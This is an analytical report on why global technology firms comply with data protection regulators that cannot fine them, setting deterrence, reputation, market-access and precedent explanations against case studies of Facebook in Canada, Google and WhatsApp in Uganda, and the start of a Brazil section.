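# Why powerful technology firms comply with regulators that cannot fine them

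## Regulators that cannot fine, and three explanations of why firms obey them

A data protection authority is the public body that applies a country's law on the handling of personal data. Well over a hundred countries have such a law, and most require a company that collects information about people to have a lawful reason for doing so, tell them what it does with the information, keep it safe, and let them see and correct it. The authority receives complaints, investigates companies and publishes guidance, and in many countries it also keeps a register of the organisations that handle personal data. When it finds a breach, it can usually issue a recommendation, which is not binding by itself, or a corrective order (called an enforcement notice in some countries), which obliges the company to change a practice.

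The consequences of ignoring a regulator's order depend heavily on location. An authority in the European Union can impose an administrative fine, which needs no criminal case, of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In 2023 Ireland's authority fined Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, 1.2 billion euros. Many authorities in Africa, Asia and Latin America have no comparable power. Yet Google, Meta, LinkedIn and other firms have often done at least part of what these authorities asked. Their reasons are hard to establish because companies rarely publish them, and those they do publish tend to be flattering.

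An authority can lack an effective power to fine in four ways:

- The law gives it no such power. Canada's federal privacy commissioner can make recommendations to a company and ask a court for an order, but cannot fine it for mishandling data.
- The law grants the power, but the power is not yet in force, as in Brazil in the first half of 2021.
- Only a court can fine. In Hong Kong a company pays only if a court convicts it of ignoring the privacy commissioner's enforcement notice.
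- The maximum fine is trivial for the firm. Uganda's law provides for a daily fine that a company of Google's size would not notice.

### What fines alone predict

The standard economic account of lawbreaking comes from a 1968 article by Becker, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). It assumes that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs. Becker meant the analysis to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery.

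Economists who study pollution control turned the idea into a rule for firms. In the version that Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, sets out, a fine is a cost of doing business like any other, and a firm complies only if

c ≤ p × F

where c is the cost of complying, p the probability that the regulator catches and punishes the firm, and F the size of the fine.

In a hypothetical case, an authority orders a platform to rebuild its consent screens, which would cost the company $5 million in engineering and lost advertising. If the largest possible fine is $100,000 and the firm thinks it has a 50% chance of paying it, refusing costs $50,000 on average, a hundredth of the cost of obeying. Refusing would still be cheaper if the fine were certain. If the authority could instead fine the firm $1 billion, a 5% chance of the full fine would cost $50 million on average, ten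 times the cost of obeying, so by this logic the firm would obey.

Heyes points out that, in this model, the size of the fine determines whether a firm breaks the rule at all, while the rate at which the fine grows with the offence determines how badly the firm breaks it. A firm that has decided to pay a small flat fine therefore gains nothing by obeying half of the order. If only fines mattered, firms would defy a weak regulator completely. When a firm obeys in part, either that part cost it almost nothing or something other than the fine influenced it.

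### Harrington's puzzle

Older evidence suggests that firms obey more than the model implies. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington described a pattern in American pollution control that other writers now call the Harrington paradox. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing* (1999), state it in three parts: the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it observes, the expected penalty when it does is small compared with the cost of complying, and firms still comply a significant portion of the time. Heyes gives Connecticut as a typical example from Harrington's data. In an average year the state knew of 800 violations and imposed 21 penalties averaging 221 dollars each, or less than six dollars per known violation.

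Harrington's own explanation still assumes that firms are rational but changes the regulator's strategy. Suppose complying costs a firm 15 a year and the law caps the fine at 10. If the regulator fines every violation, no firm complies, because the fine is less than the cost of complying. Now suppose the regulator inspects every firm once a year and keeps one list of firms in good standing and another of firms on watch. If a firm in good standing violates, the regulator forgives it but moves it to the watch list. If a watched firm violates, the regulator fines it, and if it complies, the regulator restores it to good standing. A watched firm can violate every year and pay 20 over two years, or comply in the first year for 15 and violate without a fine in the second. Alternating is cheaper, so the firm complies every other year and never pays a fine. Heyes and Rickman get a similar result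 with a regulator that trades across matters instead of across time, overlooking a breach at one plant in return for compliance at another.

A data protection authority would struggle to do the same. If its fine is 100,000 dollars and obeying costs the firm 5 million, the authority would have to leave the firm alone for roughly 49 years out of every 50, or overlook 49 breaches to cure one, to make compliance worthwhile. These strategies work when the law caps the fine somewhat below the cost of obeying, but they do little for a regulator whose fine is a tiny fraction of that cost.

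The finding is also less secure than its fame suggests. When Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested Harrington's two-list scheme in a laboratory for *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, compliance responded less sharply than the theory predicts. Enforcement data from Norway suggest a simpler explanation of the paradox. Firms there commit minor violations freely because the authorities rarely punish them, but commit serious ones less often because they face a credible threat of harsh punishment. If that holds elsewhere, some compliance that appears unforced is a response to a threat that the average fine conceals.

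Large firms seem to think about fines less than small ones do. Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham interviewed facility managers in the electroplating and chemical industries for *Motivating Management* and found that deterrence in any form worried small and medium-sized companies far more than large ones. Most of the companies in this report are among the largest in the world, so there is good reason to look for other motives for their compliance.

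### Reputation

The reputational explanation is that firms comply to avoid losing users, staff, partners or goodwill when a regulator publicly criticises them. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton developed a version of it in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* to explain why pulp and paper mills often did more about pollution than the law required. They use "social licence" to mean the demands that neighbours, campaigners and the wider public make of a firm, whether or not the law also makes them. Losing this licence damages the firm's reputation, and can also lead to tougher regulation, because an angry public may push officials to enforce existing rules harder or write stricter ones.

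A regulator can deliberately provoke public pressure on a company by naming it and publishing critical information about it. The legal scholar Sharon Yadin calls this practice "regulatory shaming" in *Regulatory Shaming* (2019). The tactic is attractive to regulators that cannot fine, because they can nearly always hold a press conference.

The strength of social licence pressure depends on who hears the complaint. Heyes notes that private individuals can influence a firm as employees, investors or customers. Customers seem to have the least power over a messaging service, since leaving WhatsApp in protest means losing that way of reaching everyone who stays on it. Staff, investors and advertisers have more choice, but few of them live in the country whose authority is complaining. *Unexplored aspects of the social licence for SMEs*, a study based on interviews with the owners and managers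 of 110 small and medium-sized manufacturers, found social licence pressure generally weak and ordinary regulation still essential. The pressure seems to work only on conspicuous firms. Global platforms are conspicuous, but a small authority's rebuke may get no coverage beyond the local newspapers.

### Market access

The market-access explanation is that firms comply because the state could restrict their service, or block it by ordering network operators or app stores to make it unavailable in the country.

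*The Brussels Effect* (2020), by the law professor Anu Bradford, is the best-known account of how a market disciplines foreign companies. Bradford gives five conditions that explain why global firms so often apply European Union rules outside Europe. The market must be large, its government must be able to enforce its rules, and those rules must be strict. The rules must also govern something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. Finally, the firm must find it impractical or too costly to run a separate version of its product for each market. A small country with a weak authority fails at least the first two conditions, and a company that can switch off a feature for one country's users does not meet the last.

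That limits the argument less than it might appear, because a small state usually wants a change only at home, not a rewrite of Google's policies for the whole world. Its threat only has to cost the firm more than complying locally would. Say the platform earns 20 million dollars a year in the country, and refusing the order adds a 10 per cent chance of a year-long block. The expected loss is 2 million dollars, which is too little to make the firm accept a change that costs 5 million. For that, the firm would have to think refusal added at least a 25 per cent chance of a block.

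Few governments can credibly threaten to block a service, since blocking also hurts the state. Small businesses take orders over WhatsApp, ministries depend on it, and voters notice when it disappears. A company may therefore discount the threat unless the government has blocked a service before. Companies also care about future growth, so a market that earns little today can still be worth protecting.

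### Precedent

The precedent-avoidance explanation is that firms comply or settle to prevent a formal ruling that other regulators or courts could copy. It comes from Marc Galanter's article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), which contrasted parties who go to court once, such as accident victims, with "repeat players", such as insurance companies, who face the same kind of dispute many times. An accident victim cares about the money, while an insurer also cares about the rule the court will set for later claims. The insurer therefore settles cases it expects to lose badly and fights those where a judgment would probably favour it, so over the years the reported cases tilt towards the insurer.

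A global platform deals repeatedly with regulators in many countries. Many of those countries modelled their data protection laws on Europe's, so an authority in one can borrow another's reasoning about what counts as valid consent, though it doesn't have to. A finding that comes with a fine of a few thousand dollars could therefore cost the platform far more if ten other authorities follow its reasoning.

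The fear of setting a precedent also gives a firm a reason to refuse. If WhatsApp lets people in one country opt out of some use of their data, a regulator in a neighbouring country can ask why its own citizens may not. A firm will therefore try to avoid a ruling without making a concession that other regulators can copy, by settling early, admitting nothing, calling the change voluntary and confining it to one country.

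Heyes reviews models of contested enforcement in which a firm can reduce a penalty either by behaving better or by spending more on lawyers. In some of them, firms respond to a higher fine mostly by spending more on lawyers. By the same logic, a trivial fine should provoke hardly any legal resistance, since the firm has little money to save. When a company spends heavily on contesting a tiny fine, it is probably worried about what the ruling would mean elsewhere.

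### The extended inequality

Adding one term for each explanation gives

c ≤ pF + R + M + (D − K)

R is the reputational loss the firm would avoid by complying. M is the added probability of a block multiplied by the profit a block would destroy. D is the expected cost of an adverse ruling that others copy, and K is the expected cost of a concession that others copy. The precedent term, D − K, can therefore be negative.

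Suppose that refusing the 5 million dollar order again has expected costs of 50,000 dollars for the fine, 1 million for reputation and 2 million for the risk of blocking, plus 3 million abroad from an adverse ruling. If a public concession would bring copycat demands with an expected cost of 5 million, the right-hand side comes to 1.05 million and the firm refuses. If the order, country and fine stay the same but a quiet settlement reduces the expected cost of copycat demands to half a million, the right-hand side rises to 5.55 million and the firm complies.

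The inequality is a simplification, and nobody has measured its terms for any of the companies concerned. The terms also affect one another. A threatened block makes headlines, which raises R, and public anger may make a government more willing to block, which raises M. Within a company, lawyers who fear a precedent and product managers who want to launch on time may weigh the same order quite differently. The inequality is useful mainly for distinguishing the explanations and working out what evidence would favour each.

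| Explanation | What one should see if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Compliance follows press coverage; firms make visible fixes and announce them; recommendations work about as well as binding orders | Quick compliance with a demand nobody reported; long defiance under heavy criticism |
| Market access | Compliance rises with the value of the market and the state's record of blocking; firms move close to a deadline and change the service only in that country | Compliance where the state has no means or no will to block |
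| Precedent | Firms settle before a formal finding and admit nothing; they appeal against tiny fines; the size of the market matters little | Firms let adverse rulings stand, or publicise concessions that others can cite |

A single case will seldom separate the three. Blocking threats, bad press and draft rulings tend to arrive in the same month.

### Simpler explanations

Compliance may be so cheap that a firm needs little of this pressure. Filling in a registration form or naming a local contact costs a large company almost nothing, and when the cost of complying, c, is close to zero, even a weak threat is enough.

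A firm may also comply because it already does the same thing elsewhere. Once a company has built a consent screen for Europe, it has paid most of the engineering cost of offering it in Kenya, although it may still lose revenue from data it can no longer use. If the firm's concession closely matches what it already provides in a stricter country, that country's regulator deserves most of the credit.

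Firms may also comply because a stronger agency stands behind the weak one. A data protection authority that cannot issue fines may share a building, a minister or a case file with a telecoms regulator that can withdraw licences or a competition authority that can fine heavily. The firm is then responding to the stronger agency, even though the letter comes from the weaker one. An observer can easily miss this, as the Norwegian pollution data illustrate.

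Finally, firms may comply because their employees can be punished. Heyes describes cases in which a regulator would do better to punish the employee directly than to fine the shareholders, and notes that a company cannot take over an employee's prison sentence. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested a Facebook vice-president after WhatsApp did not hand over messages in a criminal investigation. Firms have to consider the safety of their local staff, so if personal liability drives compliance, they should be more defiant where they employ nobody.

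### How much compliance

"Facebook complied" can describe very different responses, so the degree of compliance matters as much as the fact. Paper compliance means registering, writing assessments or publishing notices without changing the product. A product change alters what users see or can do, or delays a feature. A business change means giving up an activity or a use of data that earns the firm money.

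Firms generally find it easier to file paperwork than to change a product, and easier to change a product than to change how they do business. Registration alone is therefore weak evidence for any of the three explanations, since even a slight concern of any kind would lead a firm to register. A slight concern does not adequately explain why a firm would change its business for a regulator whose fines are trivial.

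Compliance is also hard to measure. Authorities often announce it based on what the company has told them, and data practices inside a company's servers are harder to inspect than emissions from a chimney. Even in environmental statistics, Heyes warns, "compliant" is nearly always the default label. He cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3 per cent of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

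### Facebook in Canada

Canada is far richer than most countries whose regulators cannot fine, but it allows a rare comparison because the same company, under the same statute, obeyed the regulator once and refused ten years later.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner enforces the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA). The commissioner can investigate and make recommendations but cannot fine companies, and only the Federal Court can order them to change. In July 2009, after a complaint by a law clinic at the University of Ottawa, the commissioner's office concluded that Facebook gave outside developers of games and quizzes too much access to users' information, among other failings. The following month, Facebook agreed to change its platform worldwide so that applications would have to ask for each category of data they wanted.

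The second dispute concerned "thisisyourdigitallife", a quiz application launched in November 2013, whose data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Only 272 Canadians installed it, according to CIPPIC (2026), the same Ottawa clinic, but Facebook estimated that the data of more than 600,000 may have been disclosed, because the application could also collect information about users' friends. In April 2019 the commissioner found that Facebook had failed to obtain meaningful consent and to safeguard the data. This time Facebook disputed the findings and rejected the recommendations, saying there was no evidence that Canadians' data had gone to Cambridge Analytica. The commissioner took the case to the Federal Court in 2020.

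The litigation shows how much work it takes to enforce a recommendation once a company rejects it. In 2023 the Federal Court dismissed the case for lack of evidence. Mondaq's *Facebook Federal Court of Appeal clarifies requirements for consent under PIPEDA* recounts that the judge pointed to an evidentiary vacuum, since the commissioner had not used the power to compel evidence from Facebook and had brought no expert to explain what the company could have done differently. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that decision on 9 September 2024. Wall's *Federal Court of Appeal overturns Federal Court decision* reports that the court held Facebook had breached the Act on both consent and safeguards. The court then suspended its own order while Facebook sought a further appeal. According to its docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, the Supreme Court of Canada granted leave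 to appeal on 12 June 2025, heard the case on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision. It had still not ruled in early December 2026, more than seven years after the commissioner's findings.

Facebook accepted the commissioner's recommendations in 2009 and refused them in 2019. The basic deterrence model cannot explain the difference, because the fine was zero both times. In 2009 the commissioner mostly asked for future changes to a product that Facebook was still developing, and one redesign could serve every country. The 2019 finding was about past conduct, at a time when the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the same events and users were suing. Accepting it would have given Facebook's opponents in those cases a concession. This fits the K term in the inequality, though it is an inference from timing and Facebook has not given it as a reason. The reputational explanation fits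 poorly, because criticism of Facebook was far louder in 2019 than in 2009, yet the company was less willing to yield. Simple precedent avoidance is also hard to reconcile with the refusal, since rejecting a non-binding recommendation exposed Facebook to a judgment from the country's highest court.

More recently, Meta has dealt with the same office as Galanter would expect. In February 2025 the office informally raised concerns about how people recover hacked accounts and appeal against disabled ones. Meta made some improvements, but complaints kept rising, and the commissioner opened a formal investigation in April 2026. On 3 December 2026 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) published a letter in which Meta undertakes to use reasonable efforts to improve both processes. Under the letter, the investigation is on hold, and the commissioner will drop it once Meta has met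 its commitments, which it has six months to do. Meta admits no wrongdoing and the commissioner makes no finding, so other authorities have no ruling to copy. However, the changes are also fairly cheap and many users would welcome them, and their low cost may explain the deal as well as Galanter's argument does.

Google, however, refused to comply in a different case. Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case* (2026) reports that the company rejected the Canadian privacy commissioner's recommendation to remove specific results from searches, and that the commissioner has asked the Federal Court to order the removal. Google has removed such results for Europeans since 2014, when the European Union's highest court required it to. It therefore already has the tools and procedures, but was unwilling to do the same in Canada on request.

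## Uganda: orders to Google and WhatsApp, 2025 to 2026

Google has been more accommodating in Uganda than in Canada, although Uganda's regulator cannot fine it either. In November 2025 the company dropped its appeal against an order from the Personal Data Protection Office, Uganda's data protection authority. In 2026 WhatsApp carried out five orders from the same office without appealing. A court could have fined either company at most 60,000 shillings a day, about 16 US dollars, for disobeying.

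### Who can punish, and how much

The office opened in August 2021 inside the National Information Technology Authority, a government agency. It enforces Uganda's *Data Protection and Privacy Act* (2019), which covers anyone who handles personal data in the country and anyone abroad who handles Ugandan citizens' data. Under section 32, the office investigates complaints and may direct a company to remedy a breach. Section 5 protects it from outside direction, but section 34 lets anyone aggrieved by a decision appeal to the minister for information and communications technology. The Act does not let the office fine anyone or award compensation.

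Lawyers often describe these powers wrongly. After the Google ruling, DLA Piper, an international law firm, wrote that the office may issue administrative fines, and LEX Africa (2025), a network of African law firms, referred to administrative fines of up to 2 per cent of turnover. The 2 per cent figure comes from section 38, which lets a court add such a fine when it sentences a convicted company. The section covers only three offences: unlawfully obtaining or disclosing personal data, unlawfully destroying or altering it, and selling it. It does not cover failing to register, sending data abroad without safeguards or disobeying the office. DLA Piper's reference guide, *Data Protection in Uganda*, correctly describes fines and imprisonment as penalties imposed by the courts.

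Wanyama, in *Ugandan Regulator Finds Google in Breach of Country's Data Protection Law*, errs in the other direction by writing that the office's decisions do not bind anyone. They are binding in the sense that disobeying one is a criminal offence under regulation 48 of the government's 2021 regulations implementing the Act. The office can therefore issue corrective orders, which a court can back with a very small fine. Wanyama is right that the office itself cannot fine, unlike its counterparts in Kenya and Tanzania, and he wants Parliament to change that.

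The Global Legal Post's *Uganda* (2025) gives the fullest account of the penalties in those regulations. The table combines them with the penalties in the Act. Only a court can impose any of these penalties, and only on conviction.

| Offence | Maximum fine | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to register | 120,000 shillings (about $31) | 3 months |
| Sending data abroad without safeguards | 40,000 shillings a day (about $11) | 3 months |
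| Collecting data without consent | 60,000 shillings a day (about $16) | 6 months |
| Disobeying the office's order | 60,000 shillings a day (about $16) | 6 months |
| Unlawfully obtaining or disclosing data | 4.8 million shillings (about $1,250); a company may also pay up to 2% of turnover | 10 years |
| Selling data | 4.9 million shillings (about $1,270); a company may also pay up to 2% of turnover | 10 years |

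Section 36, on destroying or altering data, sets a minimum fine of 4.8 million shillings but no maximum, which looks like a drafting slip. Sources also disagree on the prison term for failing to register. In early 2022 Daily Monitor's *Personal Data Protection Office to punish non-compliant firms* warned of three years, while The Global Legal Post gives three months.

A company that disobeyed the office for a year would owe at most 21.9 million shillings (60,000 × 365), or roughly 6,000 dollars. Alphabet, Google's parent, receives that much revenue in under a second. Collecting the money would require a police investigation, a prosecutor willing to charge a foreign company, and a conviction.

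The turnover fine is unlikely but far larger than the daily fines. A prosecutor could argue that passing users' data to another company without a lawful basis is an unlawful disclosure under section 35. Two per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue of about 350 billion dollars is 7 billion. If Google's lawyers had put the chance of paying that at even one in ten thousand, the expected cost would have been 700,000 dollars, more than a century of daily fines. There is no sign in the published accounts that anyone threatened Google or WhatsApp with this charge, and a Ugandan court would struggle to collect the money from an American company. Still, Joel Basoga, a Kampala technology lawyer, told a local magazine that breaking the data protection law may bring a fine of up to 2 per cent of turnover, and the companies may have heard similar advice.

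### Google registers its objections

On 9 October 2024 four Ugandan activists, Frank Ssekamwa, Pamela Sharon Leni, Raymond Amumpaire and Mercy Awino, wrote to Google's chief compliance officer about how the company handled their data, but got no reply. On 8 November they complained to the data protection office that Google had never registered, as section 29 requires, and that it was sending their data abroad without the safeguards in section 19. They asked for compensation and for an order that Google keep Ugandans' data in Uganda (data localisation).

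The office was slow to involve Google. It heard the complainants without the company on 21 November, according to Nile Post's *Activists sue Data Protection Office, Google over alleged Data Violations*, but did not ask Google for a response until 12 March 2025, when it set a deadline of fourteen days. Google first replied on 3 July, more than three months after that deadline, and asked for two more weeks. The office gave it one. Katusiime's *Uganda hammers Google over data violations* reports that the complainants petitioned the Attorney General about the office's inaction. They also sued the office and Google together.

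Google filed its defence on 10 July. It accepted that it processed Ugandans' data and that it had not registered (Uganda Registration Services Bureau, *Uganda's data protection office finds Google in breach of privacy*, 2025). Regulation 15(2) lets the office exempt some categories of organisation by publishing a notice in the official gazette. The office had never published one, so Google argued that the duty to register had not yet taken effect. Google also said that the rules on sending data abroad applied only to companies "domiciled" in Uganda, that its global privacy policy already met the law's accountability standards, and that compensation and data localisation were beyond the office's authority.

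Baker Birikujja, the office's acting director, ruled against Google eight days later, on 18 July 2025. PPC Land's *Uganda orders Google to register as data processor in landmark privacy ruling* quotes the decision at length. Birikujja held that everyone must register until the office publishes an exemption. That is surely right, since otherwise the office could suspend the whole register by doing nothing. He held that the Act applies to Google even though it is based abroad, because section 1 covers anyone outside Uganda who handles Ugandan citizens' data. He also pointed out that Google is registered with the Uganda Revenue Authority and pays it value added tax and a digital services tax.

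Google's argument about domicile was better than the coverage suggested. Section 19 applies to a controller or processor "based in Uganda" that stores data elsewhere. Section 1 brings foreign companies under the Act, but a judge could reasonably conclude that Section 19's narrower wording covers fewer of them. Paying Ugandan tax shows that Google does business in the country, but not that it is based there. Google therefore would have had a fair chance of overturning half of the ruling if a court had considered it.

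The ruling contained three orders. Within thirty days Google had to:

1. register with the office;
2. supply the contact details of its data protection officer, the employee responsible for compliance;
3. submit evidence of the legal basis and safeguards for sending Ugandans' data abroad.

Birikujja agreed with Google that the office could not award compensation, and he made no order for data localisation "at this stage".

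None of this would have demanded much of Google. DLA Piper puts the registration fee at 100,000 shillings, about 30 dollars, and says that the process takes four to seven working days. Registration must be renewed every year. Applicants sign an undertaking not to store data in countries without equivalent protection, but the office has never published a list of countries that qualify. It also told Google that companies can send data abroad without advance permission if they keep records that it can inspect. The order requires Google to provide only contact details for its "designated" data protection officer, according to the text quoted in Kasule and Odeng's *Google declared in breach of Uganda's data protection laws*. HapaKenya's *Google commits to comply with Uganda's data protection law after court case* reports a stricter requirement, that the officer be based in Uganda.

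Google appealed to the minister anyway, but withdrew the appeal on 5 November 2025. HapaKenya attributes the withdrawal to the complainants' defence of the ruling and an "intervention" by the minister, without explaining what the minister did. Condia's *Google agrees to comply with Uganda's data privacy law* reports that Ssekamwa confirmed the withdrawal on LinkedIn, and Techpoint Africa's *Techpoint Digest 1235* says Google quietly pulled out.

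It is unclear whether Google has registered. It withdrew its appeal, and all three outlets reported that it had accepted its obligations, but by early December 2026 no published report had confirmed that it had carried them out. Section 30 of the Act lets anyone see the register on request, so it should be easy to check in Kampala whether Google is on it.

### WhatsApp does what it is told

AdLegal International, a consumer advocacy group in Kampala, filed the second complaint, about the privacy policy WhatsApp introduced in January 2021. AdLegal said the policy let WhatsApp share the data of about 10 million Ugandans with Meta without their freely given consent. It also accused WhatsApp of collecting more data than a messaging service needs, telling Ugandans less than it told users in some other countries, and sending data abroad without showing that it met the Act's requirements.

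WhatsApp and Meta argued, as Google had, that they had no presence in the country. The office rejected this on 20 February 2026 and upheld part of the complaint. The lawyers Basoga and Wanyanga describe the decision in *Why WhatsApp has been directed to stop processing Ugandan users data*. The office accepted that WhatsApp may lawfully process the data it needs to deliver messages and keep the service secure, but found that WhatsApp had not justified collecting more for analytics and for connecting its service with Meta's other products. It also found that the policy did not link each kind of data to a purpose and a legal basis, and that WhatsApp had not shown that its transfers of data abroad were lawful. The article's headline says that WhatsApp must stop processing Ugandans' data, but the lawyers mention no such order in the text.

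The office found that WhatsApp had not caused material harm in the usual sense of physical or financial injury. However, it widened the concept to include damage to people's autonomy and dignity, and held that the policy's defects had weakened users' ability to control their own information. It also added Meta to the case because the policy disclosed that WhatsApp shares users' data with its parent company. Basoga and Wanyanga worry that, on this reasoning, an outside hosting company could be drawn into a case merely for receiving the data.

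The office issued five corrective orders against WhatsApp and included Meta only to make sure they took effect. Published accounts do not list all five. Kyamutetera (2026), in *Uganda*, describes four demands: to register, to bring data handling into line with the Act, to safeguard transfers abroad, and to match privacy policies to Ugandan standards.

WhatsApp did not appeal within the thirty days allowed. On 17 July 2026 the office confirmed by letter that the company had completed the corrective measures on time, according to BusinessTimes Ug's *WhatsApp Updates Privacy Policies After Uganda Data Protection Enforcement*, which lists them. The next table grades those measures alongside the orders to Google.

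| Company | Measure | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Register, name a data protection officer, document transfers abroad | Paper compliance, promised but unconfirmed |
| WhatsApp | Data protection impact assessment | Paper compliance |
| WhatsApp | Assessment of whether data is adequately protected abroad | Paper compliance |
| WhatsApp | Legitimate interests assessment | Paper compliance |
| WhatsApp | Privacy notice specific to Uganda | Paper compliance |
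| WhatsApp | Fuller explanations of data collection and sharing, and of users' rights | Paper compliance |
| WhatsApp | Stronger consent mechanisms | Product change at most |

The consent mechanisms are the only item on the list that might have changed what Ugandans see in WhatsApp, and BusinessTimes Ug does not describe them. A new screen that gave users a real choice to refuse sharing with Meta would change the product, and possibly the business if many people refused. Rewording the notice but keeping the same "agree" button would be closer to paperwork. The list does not include registration, even though Kyamutetera reported that the office had ordered it.

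The list is most disappointing on the finding that mattered commercially, the office's conclusion that WhatsApp collected more data than it could justify. It includes no reduction in what WhatsApp collects or shares with Meta. WhatsApp instead produced a legitimate interests assessment, a document familiar from European law in which a company argues that its reasons for using data without consent outweigh the effect on the people concerned. The assessment may therefore have given WhatsApp a justification for the disputed collection without reducing it.

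Legitimate interests are also a doubtful ground in Ugandan law. Section 7 of the Act allows a company to process personal data without consent in a few cases, including contracts, medical purposes and legal obligations. It does not list legitimate interests, although the Global Legal Post's guide to the Act and regulations does. If the office accepted the assessment as a basis for using data beyond messaging, WhatsApp gained something valuable.

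### Why they gave way

Neither company has published its reasons, so explanations have to be based on what each did and when. The low cost of complying explains a good deal. Suppose registration costs Google 2,000 dollars a year, including the fee and staff time. Refusing risks a fine of 6,000 dollars a year, so registering makes sense if Google thinks it has at least a one in three chance of having to pay the fine. On these numbers the basic deterrence model nearly works, though it fails badly for most of the companies in this report.

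Google hired lawyers to contest a 30-dollar registration. It must have spent more on its defence than registration would have cost for years, which suggests that it cared about the principle. By registering, Google would concede that a country where it claims no physical presence can regulate it, and other African authorities could ask for the same. The K term in the inequality represents this cost of a concession that others copy.

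Concern about precedent is harder to reconcile with how the case ended. A company trying to avoid an adverse ruling would have settled before July 2025 or kept fighting with its best argument. Google did neither and left the ruling standing. Basoga and Wanyanga explain that the office built on the Google decision when it required WhatsApp to show that the countries receiving Ugandans' data protect it as well as Uganda does. That order came three and a half months after Google withdrew its appeal.

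Google had little reason to care about that, because the precedent term includes only losses the company itself expects to bear, and the next company in line was a competitor. Withdrawing also spared Google a decision from the minister, which would have carried more weight abroad than one signed by an acting director. The end of the Google case therefore neither refutes nor supports the precedent explanation.

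WhatsApp did not appeal, perhaps because Meta had concluded that it could live with the ruling. Although the ruling sounded hostile, it confirmed that WhatsApp's core processing was lawful, found no material harm of the usual kind and limited Meta's role. An appeal to a minister would have put all of that at risk. This would fit Galanter's account of repeat players, who leave acceptable rulings alone. Meta had recently settled a dispute over a $32.8 million fine in Nigeria, where the stakes were much higher.

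### Blocking

A threat to cut off access is more believable in Uganda than in most countries. In January 2021, days before a general election, Facebook removed a network of accounts that it linked to the ministry of information and communications technology. President Yoweri Museveni then announced a ban on Facebook, and the government shut down the internet around the vote. It restored the connection within days but kept Facebook blocked, and for most of the next five years Ugandans could reach the site only through a VPN. The minister of information and communications technology also hears appeals against the data protection office's decisions.

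The government did much the same at the next election. The Internet Society (2026) reports that the Uganda Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, suspended internet access from 13 to 18 January 2026 after publicly saying it would not. It then ordered Facebook, Messenger and WhatsApp blocked. Starlink, the satellite internet company, had already switched off its service in Uganda on 1 January at the commission's request. By late February, Instagram, TikTok and X had worked normally for a month, while Facebook and Messenger remained disrupted. Disruption to WhatsApp spiked from 18 February to 20 February, the day of the WhatsApp ruling.

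The data protection office cannot order a block, but the Communications Commission can, and Kasule and Odeng mention that the two have signed a memorandum of understanding to strengthen enforcement. Nobody has reported what the memorandum commits either side to do. A cautious company lawyer would still notice it, and the law firm Bowmans warns clients in *Registration with the Personal Data Protection Office* that the office can enlist other authorities against them.

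Even so, Uganda's record of blocking platforms is weaker evidence than it first appears. The market-access term depends on how much likelier a block becomes if the company refuses, and Uganda has blocked platforms over elections and public order, with no known link to privacy law. Facebook was already blocked when the office ruled against WhatsApp. The Internet Society still listed the block on Meta's services as ongoing after more than 165 days, well into the period when WhatsApp was carrying out its orders. If the government will block Meta whether or not it obeys, complying with the orders does not protect its access to the market.

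However, refusal would have to raise the risk of a block only slightly to make compliance worthwhile, because the orders were so cheap to follow. Suppose the assessments and the new notice cost WhatsApp 200,000 dollars in legal work, which is more than thirty years of the daily fine, and a year-long block would cost Meta 20 million dollars. Compliance would then be worthwhile if refusal raised the chance of a block by one percentage point. Meta had just seen the state disrupt its service and might well have assumed an increase that large. This explains Google's decision less well, because the Internet Society does not list Google's services among those blocked in 2026. But Google withdrew its appeal two months before an election, when any foreign platform would have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the government.

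### Headlines and prison cells

Publicity had little visible effect on either company. Google ignored a private letter and missed the regulator's deadline, then appealed after the ruling made headlines across Africa. Coverage was fading by the time Google withdrew its appeal, and the public learned of the withdrawal from a complainant. Google would probably have announced it if it had been trying to repair its reputation. Similarly, the public learned of WhatsApp's changes from the regulator's letter.

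People within reach of the Ugandan authorities risk prison. On 23 July 2025, five days after the Google ruling, the office secured its first conviction, against Ronald Mugulusi, the director of a company behind a lending app. One of the two counts was failure to register, a breach the office had also found in Google's case. In June 2026 Daily Monitor (2026) reported that a Kampala court had sentenced Finah Atlist, an agent for another lending app, to a fine of 100,000 shillings or two months in prison for sharing a client's identity document. The fine equalled the fee for a year's registration and was about a fiftieth of the maximum for her offence.

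Both defendants worked for small local lenders, and the police could find them. The officers of a foreign company commit an offence only if they knowingly and wilfully authorise the breach, and the people who decide Google's privacy policy do not live in Kampala. The convictions show that the office can bring a case to court, but they probably did little to worry executives in California.

### Work already done elsewhere

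WhatsApp had experience with much of what it did in Uganda. European law has required impact assessments and similar paperwork since 2018, and WhatsApp already published a separate privacy policy for Europeans, so its lawyers had templates to adapt. Part of AdLegal's complaint, that Ugandans received less information than some other users, has also come up in South Africa. Techpoint Africa's *South Africa's Information Regulator serves WhatsApp enforcement notice for privacy compliance* reports that the regulator there objected to WhatsApp's use of different terms and privacy policies inside and outside Europe. In Brazil five years earlier, WhatsApp had also defended the January 2021 policy before an authority that could not yet fine it.

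## Brazil: WhatsApp's privacy policy before the regulator could fine, 2021

Brazil's new data protection authority, the Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), could not impose sanctions until August 2021. By then WhatsApp had dropped its threat to cut off users who rejected its new privacy policy, but it took much longer to change the policy itself.

### The ultimatum

On 4 January 2021 WhatsApp told its users they had to accept new terms by 8 February or lose access to the app. About 146 million Brazilians used it, according to *Inter-agency coordination and digital platform regulation*, an academic study of the case based on interviews with officials.

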